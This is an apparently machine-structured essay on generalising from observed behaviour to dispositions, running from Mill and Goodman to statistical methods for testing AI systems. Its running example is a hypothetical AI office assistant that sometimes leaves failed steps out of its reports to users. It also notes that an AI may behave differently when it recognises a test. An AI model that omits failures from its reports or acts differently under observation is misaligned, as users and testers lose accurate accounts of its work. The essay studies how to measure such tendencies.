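# Generalising about agents whose behaviour varies with circumstances

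## Why one sample can settle a question about a metal but not about a person

Generalising about an agent means using a limited record of its behaviour to infer how it will behave in situations where nobody has observed it. An agent is a person, an animal or an AI system whose behaviour depends on its circumstances and on how it interprets them. Employers make such inferences when they interview applicants, and AI companies make them when they test a model before release. They want to know the agent's disposition, which is what it would do, or how likely it would be to do it, under given conditions.

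Induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, is much safer in some fields than in others. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new metal can report it as the melting point of that metal. Someone who watches a stranger lose his temper once, or even several times, has learned much less about the stranger.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill compared two inductions. When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, other chemists accept, on the strength of one specimen, that those properties hold for every specimen anywhere. If they want the experiment repeated, it is because they doubt that the chemist did it properly. But all the black crows anyone has ever seen, Mill wrote, would not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught and examined a grey one in some unexplored region. Mill asked why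 a single instance is enough for the chemist when "myriads of concurring instances" do so little to establish that all crows are black. He thought that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

Counting observed cases does not explain why some generalisations are safer than others. For thousands of years Europeans saw only white swans, and they wrongly concluded that all swans are white. They also saw only people whose heads sit above their shoulders, and the evidence for that generalisation was if anything slightly weaker, because the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported people whose heads grow below them. Yet hardly anyone expects an expedition to find such people, because human beings do not vary in where their heads are, whereas birds may well vary in colour. Mill thought this judgement was correct, but that explaining it would take a deeper theory of induction than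 people usually used. More than a century later, John Norton's *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002) reviewed the main attempts to build a logic on the step from "some As are B" to "all As are B", and found nothing in them that separates a strong inference from a weak one of the same form.

### Uniform in what respect?

One common answer appeals to natural kinds, which are classes, such as chemical elements, whose members share many properties for a common reason. Pieces of copper have the same density, melting point and many other properties because they consist of the same sort of atom, so a discovery about one piece carries over to the next. The things in a coat pocket may share little besides their location, so a discovery about a bus ticket in the pocket does not carry over to the keys beside it. Philosophers call a property or category projectible when observed cases support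 conclusions about unobserved ones.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show that projectibility is harder to define than it looks. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds dug up after the date will be blue. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, answered that green emeralds form a kind, and that a predicate is projectible when it is true of all and only the members of a kind. Quine acknowledged that this account relies on a general notion of similarity whose scientific standing is doubtful.

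Knowing what kind of thing a sample is does not settle which descriptions of it generalise. Norton's later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives the example of common salt, a clear natural kind. From one grain that is a perfect cube, a chemist would infer that every grain belongs to the cubic system, a family of crystal shapes with three equal axes at right angles, but would not infer that every grain is a perfect cube.

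How many cases a generalisation needs depends on how much the kind varies in the respect in question. Drawing on Thagard and Nisbett's *Variability and confirmation* (1982), Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues proposed in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983) that people's beliefs about this variability are a large part of the answer to Mill's question. People generalise from one case when they believe the kind is uniform in that respect, but want many cases when they believe it varies. A strong enough belief that it varies can properly stop them from generalising at all.

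They tested whether people reason this way by questioning 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course. Each student imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island and meeting three new things: a bird called the shreeble, a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. The questionnaire gave two properties for each: the shreeble was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree, the Barratos man was brown-skinned and obese, and the floridium burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. Some students read about one case of each kind, others about three and others about twenty, and every case in a sample had the property. The students then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or floridium on the island would have it too, and explained why.

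After a single case, the most common estimate was 100 per cent for both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos. Students gave lower estimates after twenty blue shreebles, twenty nests in eucalyptus trees or twenty obese tribesmen than after one piece of floridium. Sample size clearly affected the estimates for obesity, but its effect on those for the birds' colour was too weak to rule out chance. The students' written reasons fit this pattern. They are counted below, with the average estimate of each group of students in brackets.

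| Kind and property | Said the kind is uniform in this | Said the kind varies in this | Gave another reason, often circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium, conducts electricity | 31 (98%) | 8 (82%) | 7 (92%) |
| Floridium, green flame | 31 (97%) | 6 (82%) | 9 (91%) |
| Barratos, brown skin | 31 (98%) | 8 (80%) | 7 (94%) |
| Shreeble, eucalyptus nest | 8 (96%) | 19 (78%) | 19 (84%) |
| Shreeble, blue | 6 (95%) | 22 (75%) | 17 (83%) |
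| Barratos, obese | 5 (79%) | 31 (53%) | 10 (62%) |

The two rows for the Barratos concern the same tribe and, in the single-case version, the same man. Students treated him as nearly conclusive evidence of the tribe's skin colour but as weak evidence of its weight. Whether the Barratos are a uniform kind therefore depends on which property is being considered. Likewise, one sample of copper settles the metal's melting point, but a buyer can learn very little from it about the price or shape of the next piece.

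The students could still be wrong about uniformity, because the experiment measured only their beliefs about an imaginary island. Such beliefs can shift for poor reasons. Quattrone and Jones had shown in 1980 that students at Princeton and Rutgers generalised more readily from one student's choice when they believed that the student came from the other university, presumably because people notice variety in their own group but miss it in others. Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 Michigan students, but had half of them first list the most common degree subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question. Making the list led them to generalise more from the choices they then saw on videotape, such as whether someone preferred to wait alone or in company, even though it did not improve the evidence.

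### What licenses the step from one to all

An inference that rests on a belief in uniformity is only as good as that belief. This idea is central to Norton's material theory of induction, which separates good inductions from bad ones by facts about the subject matter rather than by a universal rule of logic. Norton writes that "All induction is local", since the facts that justify a generalisation about crystals do not justify one about planets.

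Norton's main case is Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie processed tons of uranium ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram. From that sample she reported the crystal form of radium chloride in general, using only a few sentences of a ninety-four-page dissertation, and other chemists accepted it. They could do so because their predecessors had spent a century working out which descriptions of crystals generalise. Around 1800 René Just Haüy had proposed that the crystals of any one substance consist of minute blocks of one characteristic shape. If that were strictly true, chemists could deduce the crystal form of a substance from a single good sample. It is generally true, but there are exceptions, such as carbon, which crystallises as both graphite and diamond. Inferring from one sample to all therefore carries the specific risk that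 the substance has a second form.

Curie's wording avoided most of that risk. She reported that radium chloride crystals have exactly the same appearance as those of barium chloride. Radium and barium are close chemical relatives, so if the radium salt had a second form, the barium salt probably had one too, and the comparison would still hold. A chemist who still had doubts would learn very little from growing five hundred more crystals under the same conditions, and much more from finding out whether salts of this family take more than one form. Norton's general advice on inductive risk is likewise to investigate the fact that licenses the inference.

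Norton argues that probability theory cannot justify the generalisation without help from crystallography. Let H be the hypothesis that all samples of a salt belong to a certain crystal system, and let E be the observation that *n* samples do. Suppose that, before looking, the chemist treats the samples as unconnected, each with probability *s* of belonging to that system. The probability of E is then *sⁿ*. Since H guarantees E, H cannot be more probable than E, so its probability is at most *sⁿ*. If *s* is one half and *n* is twenty, that is less than one in a million. A chemist who starts by treating the samples as unconnected has therefore all but ruled out the generalisation in advance. The alternative is to treat them as connected, so that each sample found to belong to the system raises the probability that the next one will. But the probability calculus does not determine how much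 it should rise, which is Mill's question again.

### How people learn which things are uniform

One plausible source of the answer is experience with other kinds. Mill held that people learn the uniformity of nature late and bit by bit, from narrower regularities. He added that an induction needs uniformity only within the class of phenomena it concerns, so predictions about the planets would still hold even if wind and weather were pure chance.

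Goodman used the term "overhypothesis" for a general belief that limits which specific hypotheses are worth considering. He illustrated it with bags of marbles, and *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) expressed the idea mathematically. Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. They can now reasonably think the whole bag is black, although one marble would have been poor evidence had this been the first bag. The overhypothesis they learned from the earlier bags is that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour.

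In the model of Kemp and colleagues two numbers express what a learner knows about the stack. The first, β, is the share of black marbles across all bags. The second, α, measures how mixed the individual bags are: near zero, each bag is almost all one colour, and when α is large each bag resembles the stack as a whole. The learner estimates both from the bags already seen. If α and β are known and *n* marbles from a new bag have all come out black, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

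(*n* + αβ) / (*n* + α).

α is the number of observations needed for the evidence from a bag to weigh as much as what the learner already expected. In an illustrative stack of near-uniform bags, half of them black, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. One black marble raises the expected share of black in its bag to 95 per cent, and nineteen more can add little. In a stack of mixed bags, with α at 20 and β at 0.25, one black marble raises the expected share only to 29 per cent, and twenty in a row raise it only to 63 per cent. The same formula therefore roughly reproduces the contrast between floridium and obesity.

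Kemp and colleagues ran the model on the island problem, giving it twenty members from each of twenty earlier tribes. Every tribe was all brown or all white, while rates of obesity ran from 10 to 40 per cent. After one brown, obese member of a new tribe, the model's estimate of the tribe's share of brown members averaged 99 per cent, but it took many more cases before the model estimated that most of the tribe was obese. A rival model that could not learn α and β gave 75 per cent for both properties, whatever the earlier tribes were like. The twenty tribes were invented, so the match with the Michigan students shows only that learned uniformity could produce their answers, not that the students formed their beliefs this way.

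Experiments by Linda Smith and co-workers in 2002 provide some direct evidence that small children can learn about categories in general from a few examples. In the experiments, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks with two objects from each of four made-up categories, such as "zups". The two objects in each category had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. When the children were then shown an object from a new category and asked to pick another member from three choices, they picked the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a repeat. The model fits these experiments imperfectly, because children who had the same training without the names did not generalise to new categories. Kemp and colleagues concede that their model does not explain this failure if the children grasped which objects belonged together.

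Suppose a learner can draw 64 marbles from a stack of bags to find out how uniform the bags tend to be. Drawing 32 from each of two bags teaches the learner a lot about those two bags but little about the stack. Drawing one from each of 64 bags teaches nothing about uniformity, because it takes two marbles from the same bag to find out whether they match. Drawing two from each of 32 bags works best, even though the learner finds out little about any one bag. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) discusses this tendency of layered models to learn the general pattern from sparse data about each case. It uses the name "blessing of abstraction" and says the tendency helps explain how people learn so much from so little data.

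The model only partly answers Norton's worry. Its top level, a weak initial expectation about α, is set by hand, though Kemp and colleagues found that its exact value made little difference. More seriously, the model is given the features "colour" and "shape" from the start and only has to learn which of them are uniform. The crystallographers had to find the right feature themselves, and that was most of their work.

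### From metals to people

Everyday reasoners often fail to notice that what they see of a person is only a sample. Nisbett and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of an obvious set of possibilities. A die has six faces and anyone can throw it again, but when somebody is helpful on a Tuesday, it is unclear whether a second throw would be the same person in a different situation or a different person in the same one. Chance is also harder to see. An interviewer who meets a dour applicant cannot tell whether the applicant is phlegmatic by temperament or making an uncharacteristic attempt to look dignified, and cannot know that the conversation reached a certain topic only by accident. Daniel Kahneman suggested to the researchers that people expect a meeting with someone to provide a hologram of that person, the whole in miniature, when it provides only a sample. One of the four researchers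 made a similar mistake about weather, long believing that reports of English rain were exaggerated after spending ten days in London with drizzle on only two.

Reminding people that they are looking at a sample does help. In another of their experiments, 157 students advised a school-leaver who was choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first were happy and his friends at the second were not, but after visiting each for a day he had the opposite impression. Seventy-four per cent of the students told him to trust his visit. Only 56 per cent did when the story added that he had chosen what to see by dropping a pencil blindly onto a list. Choosing at random made his evidence better, since a random selection is less likely to mislead, but it also reminded the students that he had seen only a sample of life at each college.

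In the marble analogy, an agent is a bag, and each observation of it in one circumstance, called a run, is a marble. An interviewer who has met a thousand applicants once each has drawn one marble from each of a thousand bags. The interviewer may have learned a lot about how applicants differ from one another in interviews, but cannot tell from this how consistent any one of them is from one occasion to the next. Judging an applicant's character from a single interview requires knowing that, and the long record of research on human consistency does not justify a general assumption that people are consistent.

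Agents also differ from marbles in two ways that metals do not. First, a person responds to what a situation means to them, whereas a copper wire conducts whatever the experimenter means by the test. The same words can be a joke from a friend and an insult from a rival, so two occasions that look alike to an observer may be quite different circumstances for the agent. The right headings for classifying circumstances are therefore as hard to find as those for crystals were, and they depend partly on things the observer cannot see. Second, agents learn. Drawing a marble does not change the ones left in the bag, but someone whose employer has caught them out once may behave differently the next time because of it, so the twentieth run tests a somewhat changed agent. An AI model whose developers have frozen it does not change in this way between separate runs, though it can still adapt to earlier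 events within a run.

Being observed can also change how a person behaves. Floridium would burn green whether or not anyone was watching, but the applicant is trying to look dignified because this is an interview. An AI system that recognises a test may likewise behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. More observations of the same sort do not solve this problem. Twenty interviews with one applicant would give the employer a fairly good idea of how that applicant behaves in interviews, but the employer would still have to guess how the applicant would behave in the job.

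## Stating the claim: which agent, which behaviour, which circumstances

The word "reliable" in a job reference could mean that an applicant rarely misses a deadline, that she misses fewer than her colleagues do, that she misses them only when two projects overlap, or that she has never been more than a day late. Any one of these could be true while the others were false, and each needs different evidence. An employer checking the reference, or a company testing an AI system, has to decide which claim to test before collecting observations.

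A hypothetical AI office assistant carries out clerical jobs and then writes the user a report of what it did. When a step fails, perhaps because a file is locked or an e-mail bounces, the assistant sometimes leaves the failure out of its report. Its testers choose ten circumstances that differ in, for example, the kind of job and the instructions given with it. They run the assistant 20 times in each circumstance, make one step fail in every run, and count the reports that don't mention the failure. From lowest to highest, the counts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 6 and 12, for a total of 20 omissions in 200 runs.

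### Four claims from one set of counts

| Form of claim | What the testers might claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | Over these ten circumstances in equal shares, the program leaves out a failed step in about 10 per cent of runs. | Runs in the mix of circumstances that the claim names |
| Comparison | It leaves out failed steps more often than a rival program does. | The rival's record in the same circumstances |
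| Conditional pattern | It leaves them out in about 60 per cent of runs in circumstance 10, 30 per cent in circumstance 9 and 1 per cent in the other eight. | Repeated runs in each circumstance |
| Limit on the worst case | In none of the ten circumstances does it leave them out in more than about 60 per cent of runs. | A deliberate search for the circumstances in which it does worst |

With only 20 runs in each circumstance, all these percentages have wide margins of error. Some also apply more widely beyond the test than others.

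The average of 10 per cent depends on the testers' decision to run every circumstance equally often. Suppose circumstance 10 accounts for 1 per cent of the jobs in which a step fails in one office, circumstance 9 accounts for 2 per cent, and the other eight account for equal shares of the rest. The program would then leave out about 2.4 per cent of failures. In another office, where circumstance 10 accounts for 40 per cent of such jobs and circumstance 9 for 20 per cent, it would leave out just over 30 per cent.

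Tests of AI propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way rather than the ability to do so, often produce a single rate of this kind. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that such a rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. They imagine a system with a liking for red that has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does. A tester can therefore raise or lower the system's error rate just by changing the number of close pairs.

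Comparing the office assistant with another program requires testing a second program. Suppose a rival leaves out two failures in every circumstance, so it also scores 20 in 200. The programs tie on average, but the office assistant is much worse than its rival in circumstances 9 and 10 and slightly better in the other eight. This is an interaction, a difference between agents that changes with the circumstance, so no single ranking of the two holds in every circumstance. If one program had done better in all ten, the testers could have ranked the two without knowing how often each circumstance arises in practice.

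A limit on the worst case is easier to refute than to establish. A program that left out one failure in ten would produce 12 omissions in 20 runs less than once in ten million attempts, so the counts already rule out a limit of 10 per cent in every circumstance. But they cannot rule out an eleventh circumstance with a rate of 90 per cent, and another thousand clean runs in circumstance 1 would not help. Testers who need a limit have to look for bad circumstances, as red teams do when they try to provoke an AI system into misbehaving. A red team's success proves that the behaviour can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it will happen in ordinary use, because the team chose circumstances likely to cause it.

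The conditional pattern preserves differences that are lost in the average, and psychologists have found stable patterns of this kind in people. But "circumstance 10" is only a label, so a user with a new job to delegate cannot apply the claim until the testers say what the runs in that circumstance had in common, and those runs will have shared many features.

### One act, many descriptions

Suppose a manager snaps at a junior colleague in a budget meeting. He snaps in 2% of all his meetings, 20% of his budget meetings, and 0.5% of his conversations with juniors. These frequencies give different estimates of how likely he is to snap in next week's budget meeting, which only juniors will attend. Philosophers call the group of cases used to calculate a frequency the reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

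Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This favours budget meetings over meetings in general, but it does not help in choosing between budget meetings and conversations with juniors. Neither of those classes contains the other, and the manager may never have held a budget meeting with only juniors. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases to learn from. With enough detail every occasion is unique, and there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency.

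Philosophers have usually treated this as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. His answer to one part of the problem is that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. The manager has one probability of snapping given a budget meeting and another given a conversation with a junior, and the two do not conflict. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which one to rely on. Someone generalising about an agent can therefore always make a claim precise by stating its condition, but needs further evidence that this condition is the one that matters in the next case.

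The behaviour also needs a description. A report that leaves out a failed step may also be brief, misleading or an attempt to please, and testers who count misleading reports will get a different total from testers who count reports with a missing step. People disagree about such categories more than they may expect. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, collected 100 acts that students had named as examples of dominance, and asked 79 judges to rate how good an example each one was. The judges rated forbidding someone to leave the room as a central example and walking ahead of everybody else as a marginal one. The panel's average ratings had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual judges averaged only 0.20, so two observers working alone could easily watch the same person and count different acts.

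### What a disposition claim adds to a record of acts

Buss and Craik wanted these lists because they thought a trait is only a summary of acts. In their view, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary has performed many arrogant acts, relative to a norm for acts of that kind. An observer might follow two people for a week and count each person's dominant acts. The person with the higher count is more dominant, and the observer can forecast that this will continue, much as an insurer forecasts claims from past claims. But the trait does not explain the acts. Saying that Mary gave an order because she is dominant adds nothing to the fact that she often gives orders. The explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in her genes or her role at work.

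Some philosophers, including David Armstrong, instead identify a disposition with the state that causes the behaviour. On this view, the brittleness of glass is a certain kind of bonding between its molecules, and Mary's arrogance would be whatever state in her produces her arrogant acts.

The two views have different implications when Mary spends a week in bed with flu. She performs no arrogant acts, so a summary of that week does not count her as arrogant, but the state Armstrong has in mind may not have changed. Similarly, if two equally short-tempered people take jobs in a complaints department and an archive, their counts of short-tempered acts will differ, because a count reflects both what a person is like and what happens to them. Buss and Craik's forecast should work well as long as next month resembles last month. It gives little guidance about how the archivist would behave in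 a first week in complaints, which is the sort of question a claim about a disposition is meant to answer. The act-frequency view has the advantage of requiring anyone who calls Mary arrogant to cite the acts and name the period.

A disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A sugar lump that never gets wet is still soluble. The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out along with its difficulties, is that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to occur. Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample, and each has a counterpart among agents:

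- A fragile glass in protective packing would not break if someone struck it. The packing masks its fragility. An employee who would like to pad his expenses may likewise never do so while an auditor checks every claim.
- A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck although it is not fragile. If an e-mail system cuts every report off at 200 words, the office assistant may appear to leave out failures that it did report.
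- A dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. It would conduct electricity if touched, but only because the approaching touch changes it. Being in a test may similarly change an agent for as long as the test lasts.

A record of behaviour can therefore mislead in either direction. David Lewis responded to the case of the packed glass by stating the condition more exactly: the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. Anyone describing an agent can do the same. An employee's spotless record under an auditor does not contradict the claim that he pads his expenses when nobody checks them.

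### Whether AI tests measure dispositions

Most published scores for AI systems are averages or worst cases. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that neither measures what people want to know. In their account the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are both dispositions. A capability concerns how behaviour changes as a task becomes more demanding, and a propensity how it changes with the incentives. To measure either, a tester holds the system fixed, varies the features of the context that might matter, and estimates

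p(*v* | π, θ),

the probability of the behaviour *v* given the features of the context, π, and the system's own properties, θ. The result is a curve or a surface rather than a single score. The tester does not need to know how the system works inside, just as someone can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing any chemistry. This is a middle position between Buss and Craik's and Armstrong's: it requires evidence that the context causes the behaviour, but not an account of the state inside the agent that responds to it.

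Voudouris and colleagues compare an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. The experimenter dips eight makeshift indicators into the cup, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five of them react, so the experimenter reports a temperature of 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would score higher, but the figure depends on which indicators were available and can't be used to predict what tea outside the tested range would do.

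They also complain that scores often mix up the model with its filters, tools and instructions, so nobody knows which system the score describes. They add that many tests lack a clear target, citing a review of 445 language-model benchmarks which found that nearly half aimed to measure something with a contested or missing definition. Some questions are too dangerous to ask or too hard for any human to mark, and for these they recommend inferring the disposition from safer tasks with a similar structure, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it.

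These arguments are stronger objections to how people interpret scores than to the scores themselves. A company that knows what mix of jobs its customers send may want exactly the average over that mix, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that such summaries are useful in engineering. Their method requires the tester to choose the features π in advance, which raises the reference class problem again, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of which cues lead a language model to deceive. A tester could carefully vary the length of a job and never discover that the behaviour depends on the wording of the request instead.

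The approach can work where the relevant feature is known. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model rate what level of a propensity, such as risk aversion, would help or hinder a correct answer to each of their questions. They then estimated each system's propensity from which questions it got right, and found that an estimate from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. This was easier because they had prompted the systems to lean one way or the other and had written questions simple enough that ability hardly mattered.

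### What counts as the same agent

There is rarely any doubt about whose behaviour an observer has recorded when the subject is a person, but an AI product has several layers. These include the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. There is also a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, divides its tasks or passes on its outputs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats any reported result as applying to the whole configuration, *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*): the model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts and the user or institution that gives it authority.

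There is good evidence that the outer layers matter. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), one Claude Opus model scored 84 per cent with its best scaffold and 56 per cent with its worst on the same level of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. The third, which splits a question across several calls to the model and then combines the answers, lowered safety scores by an average of 7.3 percentage points. That average includes changes in both directions. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

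Part of the reason is that the scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options before most of the calls, so the model was answering a different kind of question. Someone testing the weights would call this a measurement flaw, but someone testing the product might count it as part of the product's behaviour. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that every paper claiming a system is aligned should state which deployed configurations its evidence covers.

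However, the whole product is not always the right choice of agent. In Voudouris and colleagues' example of the glass in its box, the box prevents most breakages, but a hard enough shake will still break the glass. A filter may likewise stop a model's harmful answers from reaching users without changing the model's disposition to give them. People can copy weights, so somebody may one day run the same model without the filter. A company worried about that needs to test the model on its own as well as the product.

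In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity associated with a language model, if any, is a candidate for having a mind. The weights seem a poor candidate because they produce such different behaviour in different conversations. A particular computer also seems a poor candidate, since a conversation may pass through several computers, each of which may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin favour either the model as it runs in a single conversation or a persona, which is a stable and recognisable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant.

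In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted into presenting itself as conscious, then asked it ten times who it was. Each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored internal states from its earlier replies towards the usual assistant character, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged, and it called itself a language model in all ten answers. They describe the result as preliminary. If it holds up, one set of weights can have at least two quite different sets of dispositions, and a tester who averages over both may not describe either accurately.

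Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider the objection that language models react too strongly to small changes in wording to have goals. One possible reply is that each session is a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the sessions. A tester who accepts the first reply has to treat the 20 runs in circumstance 10 as 20 agents observed once each. Twelve of those agents left out a failure, but the counts don't show whether any of them would do it again later in the same session. To find out, the tester would have to give each session several jobs.

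The choice of agent therefore determines what counts as a repetition:

| What the tester treats as the agent | Another run of the same agent | Effect of a new system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Any use of those weights, in any product | A new circumstance |
| The weights with one system prompt and scaffold | Another session with the same version of the product | A new agent |
| A persona | Any stretch of conversation in which the model has adopted that persona | A new agent only if the persona changes |
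| One session | A later job in the same conversation | A new agent, if it starts a new session |

Memory complicates the second row. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a language-model agent as made up partly of its context and any stored notes it retrieves, so a program that keeps notes between jobs may be a slightly different agent by its twentieth run.

The testers of the office assistant want to advise offices that will use the product as sold. They therefore define the agent as one version of the weights with one system prompt and one scaffold, and they start each run with nothing stored from earlier runs. By this definition, all 200 runs test the same agent, and the ten circumstances differ only in the jobs and in what users ask for. If the developer rewrites the system prompt next month, the counts will describe a closely related agent rather than the one on sale, and the testers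 will need some reason to think that the two behave alike.

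## Deciding how many tests to run and how varied to make them

In circumstance 1, the office assistant reported the failed step in all 20 runs. An assistant that omitted one failure in fifty would also report all 20 about two times in three, so the testers cannot conclude that this one never omits a failure in that circumstance. They can still make a best estimate of how often it does and work out how high that rate could plausibly be.

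### Repeating the same test

The oldest method for the best estimate is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If a behaviour has occurred in *K* of *N* runs, the probability that it will occur in the next run is

(*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

After 0 omissions in 20 runs, Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. Laplace derived it by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely beforehand. The rule is the formula for bags of marbles with α at 2 and β at one half, and is equivalent to adding two imaginary runs, one with an omission and one without. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead add half a run of each kind, which gives 2.4 per cent. As long as no omission has occurred, Laplace's estimate stays about twice theirs, however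 many runs the testers add.

If a behaviour appears in none of *n* test runs, testers can still set an upper limit on its rate. They find the rate *p* at which *n* clean runs would have a one-in-twenty chance of happening, by solving (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05. For 20 runs, *p* is 14 per cent, and if the true rate were any higher, 20 clean runs would happen less than one time in twenty. For large *n*, this 95 per cent upper limit is close to 3/*n*.

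| Runs without an omission | Laplace's estimate | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.10% |

Both calculations require the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Each earlier run is then an equally good guide to the next. Repeated runs of a frozen program in one circumstance are nearly exchangeable if each run starts afresh. Twenty interviews with one applicant are not, because the applicant learns from the early ones.

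A change of circumstance also breaks exchangeability. Twenty clean runs in circumstance 1 are a good guide to a twenty-first run there, but a poor guide to a first run in circumstance 10. The testers can't detect this problem from the arithmetic. If they had picked only three of their ten circumstances at random, they would have had at least a one-in-six chance of getting 60 clean runs and calculating an upper limit of 4.9 per cent, when the average rate over all ten is about 10 per cent.

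### What 200 runs are worth

The testers' estimate of 10 per cent can be wrong for two reasons. They may have picked an unusual set of circumstances, and the program may have had good or bad luck within each one. Let *B* be the variance of the true rates between circumstances and *W* the average variance of single runs within a circumstance. With *k* circumstances and *n* runs in each,

variance of the average = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*kn*).

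Extra runs in the same circumstances reduce only the second term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of this formula. It has separate terms for prompt wording and other sources of variation, and each term is divided by the number of times the tester has sampled that source.

For the office assistant, *B* is about 0.037 and *W* about 0.057, with rates written as fractions. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. If the testers treated all 200 runs as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. They get 6.3 points when they treat the circumstances as the units they sampled. About 23 independent runs would give an estimate as precise as the one from these 200.

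The loss is this large because 12 of the 20 omissions occurred in circumstance 10. The average omission rate over the other nine circumstances was 4.4 per cent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here the correlation is about 0.39. If it were zero, all circumstances would have the same rate and the 200 runs would be as informative as 200 independent runs.

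| Circumstances | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.2 points |

Doubling the runs in the same ten circumstances therefore barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 200 runs over 200 circumstances cuts it by about two-thirds. If the testers draw a new circumstance at random for every run, the runs also become exchangeable again, so the simple formulas for a best estimate and an upper limit apply to the whole mix of circumstances.

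*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors in tests of language models. Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the budget on new questions first and then on new wordings. Messing's simulations also show that confidence intervals that ignore the choice of wording become less trustworthy as the number of questions grows, because the intervals narrow while the error from using a single wording stays the same.

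### How the testers chose the circumstances

The figure of 6.3 points is right only if the ten circumstances are a random draw from the mix that the claim covers. If an office only ever gives the assistant those ten kinds of job, in equal shares, the tests cover every circumstance, so the first term of the formula drops out and the standard error is 1.7 points. The same 200 runs therefore support a fairly precise claim about these ten circumstances but a very rough one about office work in general.

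If the testers picked circumstances where they expected trouble, as a red team does, the average will probably be too high for ordinary use, and the standard error doesn't show by how much. They can correct the average only if they know how common each circumstance is and weight the results accordingly.

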